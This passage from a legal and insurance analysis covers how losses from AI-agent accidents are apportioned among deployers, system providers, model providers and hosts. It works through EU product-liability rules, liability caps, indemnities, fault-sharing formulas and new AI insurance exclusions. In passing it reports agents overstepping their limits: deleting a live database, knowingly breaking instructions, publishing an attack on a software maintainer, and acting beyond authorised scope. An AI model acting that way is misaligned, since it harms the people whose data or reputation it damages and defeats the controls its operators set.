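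California law intervenes less between businesses. It does not let a contract excuse fraud or wilful injury, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury either. English law has no general rule against contracting out of gross negligence, although Barry says companies on both sides of the Atlantic cannot do so. These restrictions fit agents poorly because they depend on what people at the company knew or intended. A provider's conduct is not wilful just because its agent knowingly breaks instructions, but it would come much closer if a manager had read warnings about the same behaviour and done nothing.

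The EU protects some victims more firmly. Under Article 15 of the new product liability Directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. A $100 cap would not bind the family whose assistant erased their photographs, if the assistant is new enough to be covered. The cap could still apply in full to PocketOS, because the Directive does not cover its business losses.

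Liability caps between companies also remain valid. A system provider that pays the family in full might recover only a year's fees from the model provider whose component failed. The Directive also lets a manufacturer agree by contract to give up any claim for reimbursement from a small software company whose defective component it built into a product. Lawmakers meant this to help start-ups sell to large manufacturers, but a manufacturer that agrees to it bears the loss.

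The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the contracts that agent supply chains lack. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Publicly available tools under free and open-source licences are exempt, but general-purpose models under such licences are not. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty to the same dates as the logging rules, the earlier being 2 December 2027.

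Under Article 25(4), a company whose agent ranks job applicants would need an agreement with its model provider, and could use it to obtain the records its own logging duty requires. Anthropic's standard terms contain no right to logs, so they might need a supplement. The rule fits less well when an agent finds a tool while running, because nobody can sign an agreement with a supplier the agent has not yet chosen. It ordinarily does not apply to coding or booking agents. Because the agreement has to cover only information and assistance, two companies can comply without deciding who pays for an accident.

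## Splitting the loss: shares, insolvency and insurance

If the companies' contracts don't settle who pays for an accident, a court has to decide how responsible each company was and how much each one owes. The amount each company finally pays also depends on which of them the victim collects from, which are bankrupt, and what they have promised one another.

### A $1 million loss among four companies

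All the figures in this example are invented. A coding agent deletes a live database, and a museum that kept its records there loses $1 million. The museum was careful, and the court accepts that it can recover this kind of loss in tort. The court finds four companies negligent and assigns each a share of the fault:

- The deployer left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read (10%).
- The system provider's software never asked anyone to confirm the deletion (40%).
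- The model provider had not tested whether its model deletes data without being asked (30%).
- The host platform ran the deletion at once instead of delaying it (20%).

Courts usually set such percentages by weighing how badly each party behaved and how much its conduct contributed to the harm, and judges can differ widely. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a car hit a 13-year-old girl who had stepped out from behind a school minibus. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on her, the appeal court 70%, and the UK Supreme Court 50%, by three votes to two. In the museum's case, moving 20 percentage points from one company to another would shift $200,000 of the loss.

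Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. The museum collects $100,000 from the deployer, $400,000 from the system provider, $300,000 from the model provider and $200,000 from the host. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the whole $1 million from one of them, probably the model provider, which then claims $700,000 in contribution from the other three. If every claim succeeds, each company pays the same as under several liability. The 1955 uniform act divides the cost equally, so each company would pay $250,000, which is two and a half times the deployer's share.

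The percentages can also determine whether liability is joint and several. In Texas, where Anysphere's users must sue, a defendant is ordinarily jointly and severally liable only if it bears more than 50% of the responsibility. None of the four does, so the museum would have to collect from each separately. The more companies in a supply chain, the less likely any of them is to pass such a threshold. California generally keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, whatever the percentages.

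### Insolvency, caps and indemnities

Suppose the system provider is insolvent and can pay nothing. Under several liability, the museum loses $400,000. Under joint and several liability, the museum recovers everything, and the other companies must cover the missing $400,000. If the law leaves that shortfall with whichever company paid the museum, the model provider bears $700,000, simply because the museum chose to collect from it.

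The Uniform Comparative Fault Act of 1977, a model law that few US states have adopted, spreads an insolvent party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The three solvent companies have 60% of the fault between them, so the model provider bears 30/60 of the $400,000, the host 20/60 and the deployer 10/60. An English court could do much the same, because the 1978 Act requires only a just and equitable result.

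A liability cap can make the final split depend on which company the museum pursues. Suppose the system provider is solvent again, but its contract caps what the model provider can owe it at $50,000, and the cap covers contribution claims. If the museum collects from the system provider, the system provider recovers $100,000 from the deployer, $200,000 from the host and only $50,000 from the model provider, and bears the remaining $650,000. If the museum collects from the model provider instead, the cap doesn't apply, because the museum never agreed to it. The model provider pays $1 million, recovers $700,000 and bears its ordinary $300,000. The museum recovers $1 million either way, so it has no reason to prefer one company over the other, but its choice shifts $250,000 between them.

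Indemnities can shift the loss down the chain to the customer. If the system provider has promised to cover third-party claims against the model provider, it bears both their shares, a total of $700,000. If the deployer has made the same promise to the system provider, the deployer bears that $700,000 instead. Only the host, which gave and received no indemnity, still pays according to its fault.

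| Final cost in thousands of dollars | Deployer (10%) | System provider (40%) | Model provider (30%) | Host (20%) | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, or joint and several liability with full contribution | 100 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| System provider insolvent, several liability | 100 | 0 | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| System provider insolvent, model provider keeps the missing share | 100 | 0 | 700 | 200 | 0 |
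| System provider insolvent, missing share spread by fault | 167 | 0 | 500 | 333 | 0 |
| $50,000 cap, museum collects from the system provider | 100 | 650 | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| System provider indemnifies the model provider | 100 | 700 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Deployer also indemnifies the system provider | 800 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

With both indemnities in place, the company least at fault bears 80% of the loss and the one most at fault bears none. But a small deployer that owes $800,000 may go bankrupt, and the system provider, as one creditor among many, would then recover only part of what it was promised.

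### Could the log supply the percentages?

Yao points out that tort law already has joint and several liability, comparative fault and contribution, but argues that courts lack a principled way to break down the interaction that led to the harm. One could try to calculate the shares from the log, since it records that interaction.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed one such measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins a vote 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six voters who backed the candidate has a degree of 1.

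Preventing any one of the four failures would have saved the museum's database: if the token had been out of reach, if the software had asked for confirmation, if the model had not chosen to delete, or if the host had waited. The loss therefore depends on each failure without any other change, so *N* is 0 and each failure has a degree of 1. Because the degrees need not add up to 1, a court would have to divide each by their total of 4, which gives every company a quarter of the loss, or $250,000.

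The Shapley value, which Shah uses for overlapping replay results, gives the same figure. The method considers every order in which the four failures could be added one at a time. The loss occurs only when all four are present, so the last one added is assigned the whole loss. Each failure comes last in six of the 24 possible orders, so its share is 6/24, or a quarter.

Both measures treat all necessary causes alike, so a deployer that misread a confusing screen and a system provider that had ignored a year of complaints would each owe $250,000. That reasonably reflects what the harm depended on, but a court dividing the loss also has to consider who should have behaved differently, and by how much.

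The result also depends on how an expert counts the failures. If the expert lists the host's account-wide tokens as a separate necessary failure, there are five failures, and the host pays $400,000 for its two. Counting companies instead of failures avoids this, but then a single company that was both model provider and system provider would pay $333,333 as one of three companies, while two separate companies would together pay $500,000 for the same failures.

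When the failures overlap, the measures give different shares, and logs can't show which formula is right. Suppose the agent could have used either of two exposed tokens, one left by the deployer and one by the system provider, and the only other cause was the model's decision to delete. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the decision has a degree of responsibility of 1 and each token has 1/2. Scaling these to sum to 1, the model provider pays $500,000 and the others pay $250,000 each. Under the Shapley value, the model provider pays about $667,000 and the others pay about $167,000 each.

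Replays can yield unequal numbers even without such overlaps. For example, one precaution might have worked in nine runs out of ten and another in five. But these numbers rank precautions by effectiveness, and the company that failed to take the most effective one isn't necessarily the most careless.

Chockler and Halpern's separate measure of blame is closer to fault. It averages a party's degree of responsibility over the situations the party considered possible. If the deployer thought there was a 2% chance that its token could delete anything, its blame for the deletion is at most 0.02. But an action log does not record what the deployer's staff believed, and the measure favours a company that never checked. A court could instead use what the deployer *should* have believed, but it would then be deciding negligence in the ordinary way.

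Formulas may be more useful in contracts. Companies that want an inexpensive default rule for accidents with several causes could agree in advance to split the loss equally among those whose listed safeguards failed. Some splits would be unfair, but disputes would be shorter.

### Making one company pay first

Victims would avoid most of this if one company paid first and then recovered from the rest, an option IMDA's working group raised. The two suggested grounds for choosing that company, wealth and closeness to the harm, can conflict. In the museum's case, the model provider or the host is probably the richest, while the deployer is closest to the harm. If the deployer were legally required to pay first but was too small to do so, the museum would need a second company to claim from.

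Paying first is expensive even for a company that later recovers everything it is owed. If the system provider pays the museum $1 million and waits three years for the other companies to reimburse $600,000, the delay costs it $144,000 at 8% simple interest, unless the court awards interest.

Britain already has such a scheme for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates the injured person and can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The scheme depends on compulsory insurance and number plates, so that the victim can identify an insurer to claim from. AI agents have neither. IMDA's paper leaves insurance outside its scope.

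### Recourse under the EU Directive

Under Article 12 of the EU's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can choose which of them to pursue. Article 14 gives a company that has paid the victim a right of recourse against the others liable under the Directive. National law determines each company's share, so the loss from identical accidents could be divided differently in different member states. The Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a start date that a correction of May 2026 moved by a day.

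Under Article 13, the conduct of a third party, such as a deployer, does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. The recitals, in the text from the Council of the European Union, give the example of an outsider who exploits a security flaw. If the museum's loss had instead fallen on a private person with a claim that the Directive covers, the manufacturers would owe that person the full amount, even though the deployer's exposed token contributed to the deletion. To recover the deployer's 10%, the manufacturers would have to rely on ordinary national law, because Article 14 applies only to companies liable under the Directive, and deployers often are not. The victim's own fault can reduce the claim.

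The rule that lets a manufacturer waive recourse against a software supplier applies only if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when its component reached the market, so a start-up that grows later keeps its protection. Under EU definitions, such an enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. Its linked and partner companies count too, so a small subsidiary of a large group doesn't qualify.

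If such a start-up had supplied the model in the example and obtained a waiver, the system provider would bear $700,000 and the start-up nothing. According to the recitals, this is justified because the manufacturer is liable for the whole product anyway. The waiver may cost the manufacturer less than it seems, because a company with 20 employees might have been unable to pay its $300,000 share. Such waivers will rarely protect the leading model providers, which are far too large to qualify.

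Article 15 binds national law as well as contracts. According to the recitals, this rules out financial ceilings, so for claims under the Directive, a member state could not adopt the monetary cap that IMDA's group considered.

### The generative-AI exclusions of 2026

A company that has to pay a share of the loss will usually ask its insurer to cover it. Until recently, many policies did not mention AI and so might cover harm caused by it by default, which the industry calls silent coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk said insurers could use them to "generally exclude this emerging exposure".

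Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports Verisk's description of the AI exclusions. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. If a business had run the agent that published the attack on the software maintainer, this last exclusion could have removed its cover.

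The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the full text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI broadly, as a learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. A language model that writes tool calls easily fits this definition. American courts also often read "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer could rely on the wording even if the worst failure was in ordinary software. The museum's host, which sells no AI, might lose its cover because an AI agent sent the command.

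For lost data, however, the exclusions change less than they appear to. Under the standard general liability form, electronic data are not tangible property, so the policy probably would not have covered the museum's loss anyway. Insurance for professional errors is more relevant to software companies, and there the insurer Berkley has gone further. Its "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies applies to the use or development of AI and to breaches of legal duties connected with it.

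Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt these exclusions. In July Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many were doing so. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption in most kinds of policy but said competition might lead some insurers to charge more instead. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that companies will use less AI if they cannot insure it.

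### Which policy pays, and for what

The PocketOS deletion shows how insurance policies can leave a loss uncovered. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses it as an example because there was no attack, malware or ransom demand. A cyber policy may cover a "security failure", but the deletion may not count as one because the agent used a valid token. The insurer Chubb warns buyers to check how their policies define that term when AI contributed to the loss. Chubb also says one AI incident may trigger cyber, crime, professional and general liability policies at once. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes the opposite danger, "gap risk", in which each insurer narrows its own cover until no policy covers the whole loss.

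Insurers will also repeat the companies' arguments about fault. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, expects customers to blame the developer and developers to blame the customer's configuration. An insurer that pays out normally takes over its policyholder's claims against the other companies, subject to any cap the policyholder agreed to. If the museum's system provider was insured, its insurer could recover no more than $50,000 from the model provider.

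Insurance may not cover the indemnities either. Many liability policies, with some exceptions, exclude obligations that a company has taken on only by contract. The deployer's insurer might pay the $100,000 for the deployer's own negligence but refuse to pay the $700,000 that the deployer had promised to cover for others.

Insurance is most useful to the victim when a company fails. If the insolvent system provider had a policy that covered $300,000 of its share, the missing amount would fall from $400,000 to $100,000. In the UK, a 2010 Act lets a victim claim directly against an insolvent company's insurer.

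### Policies written for agents

Some insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI. On 21 April 2026, three days before the PocketOS deletion, Cowbell (2026) launched a cyber policy with AI cover and limits of up to $10 million for companies with annual revenues between $250 million and $1 billion. Its policy for businesses that deploy agents goes on sale on 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

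That policy pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without a required approval. A deployer could prove this more easily if it had written down limits on what its agent could do. But the insurer could point to a token that allowed the deletion, and the two would then have to argue about which permission record defines the scope. The deployer could also qualify in other ways, because the definition includes unsafe outputs and failure to stay within established controls.

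The policy may cover money lost through unapproved transactions and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. For claims by outsiders, the announcement lists discrimination, copyright and trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage. Whether the museum's lost records count as property damage would depend on the policy's definitions. A rental firm's lost bookings seem less likely to qualify.

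Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk. It has raised $10 million, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor's records would come from outside the deployer and its suppliers, which could make them valuable evidence. But if its filter let a deletion through, Harbor might share the fault, and would then have a stake in what its own records showed.

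### What insurers want to see in the log

AIUC ties insurance to its AIUC-1 standard. Under the plan described in Fortune (2025), auditors try to make an agent fail, and the price of the insurance depends on how safe the agent proves to be. Requirement E015 of the standard, as reproduced on the compliance site myctrl.tools, requires a company to log its system's actions and outputs, where permitted, to support incident investigations. Typical evidence of compliance is a screenshot of the logging settings or some sample entries. This shows that logging worked at the time of the audit, but not that it was still on when the agent deleted something eight months later.

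AIUC was more specific in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. AIUC recommended that banks record each tool call with its parameters and result, the identities and permissions the agent used, any approvals or overrides, and the consequences. These records would cover the permissions and approvals missing from OpenTelemetry's conventions. AIUC advised against relying on a model's written reasoning, which it would treat as an unverified explanation.

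These are recommendations to banks, not conditions of an insurance policy. Cowbell's announcement mentions no logging requirement. The policy may pay for preserving evidence after an incident, but that helps only if the deployer has kept some.

Insurers also have reason to want better records. Li, an actuary, writes that the combination of thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour is what makes agents hard to price. Test scores are an imperfect substitute for records. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* argues that scores change with the test, the model version and the business, and that they are not independent when the evaluator also sells the insurance. It adds that no insurer has publicly shown that such scores predict losses.

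Even good records would not remove the risk that many agents fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the accidents are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, and the total will usually be between $80 million and $120 million. If instead all the agents run on one model, and there is a 1% chance a year that a faulty update makes them all fail, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but a year with such a failure costs the insurer $10 billion.

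### Compulsory cover and compensation funds

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer cover for AI agents with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry shared incident data and developed common standards. For catastrophes, it suggests a mutual insurer owned by the leading model developers, catastrophe bonds (which pass extreme losses to investors) and government backstops.

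Others would make insurance compulsory. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. The European Commission's 2022 proposal on AI liability did not require insurance, and the Commission later withdrew it. A duty to insure works only if insurers sell the cover. If they widely adopt the new exclusions, the duty could in effect ban agents for small companies.

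Compulsory cover would also complicate logging requirements. An insurer that makes logging a condition of cover will want to refuse payment when the log is missing, but the victim had no control over the log. Motor insurance law often deals with such conflicts by making the insurer pay the victim and letting it recover the money from the policyholder. The same rule could work for AI agents.

A compensation fund could help victims whom no insurer or company pays. Under Article 8(5) of the European Union Directive, member states may use or create compensation schemes, preferably not funded with public money, when nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent.

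The main objection to funds is that they weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose 1,000 companies finance a fund through equal levies, and one of them could prevent $50,000 of expected losses a year by spending $5,000 on testing. The testing is worthwhile overall, but it would cut that company's own levy by only $50. Insurance weakens the incentive less, because the insurer can charge careless companies more or make them pay the first part of each loss. A fund could do the same, or recover what it paid from the companies at fault, but either way it would need records that identify them. Article 8(5) reduces the problem by reserving the schemes for victims who cannot obtain compensation from anyone liable, so a solvent company at fault still has to pay.
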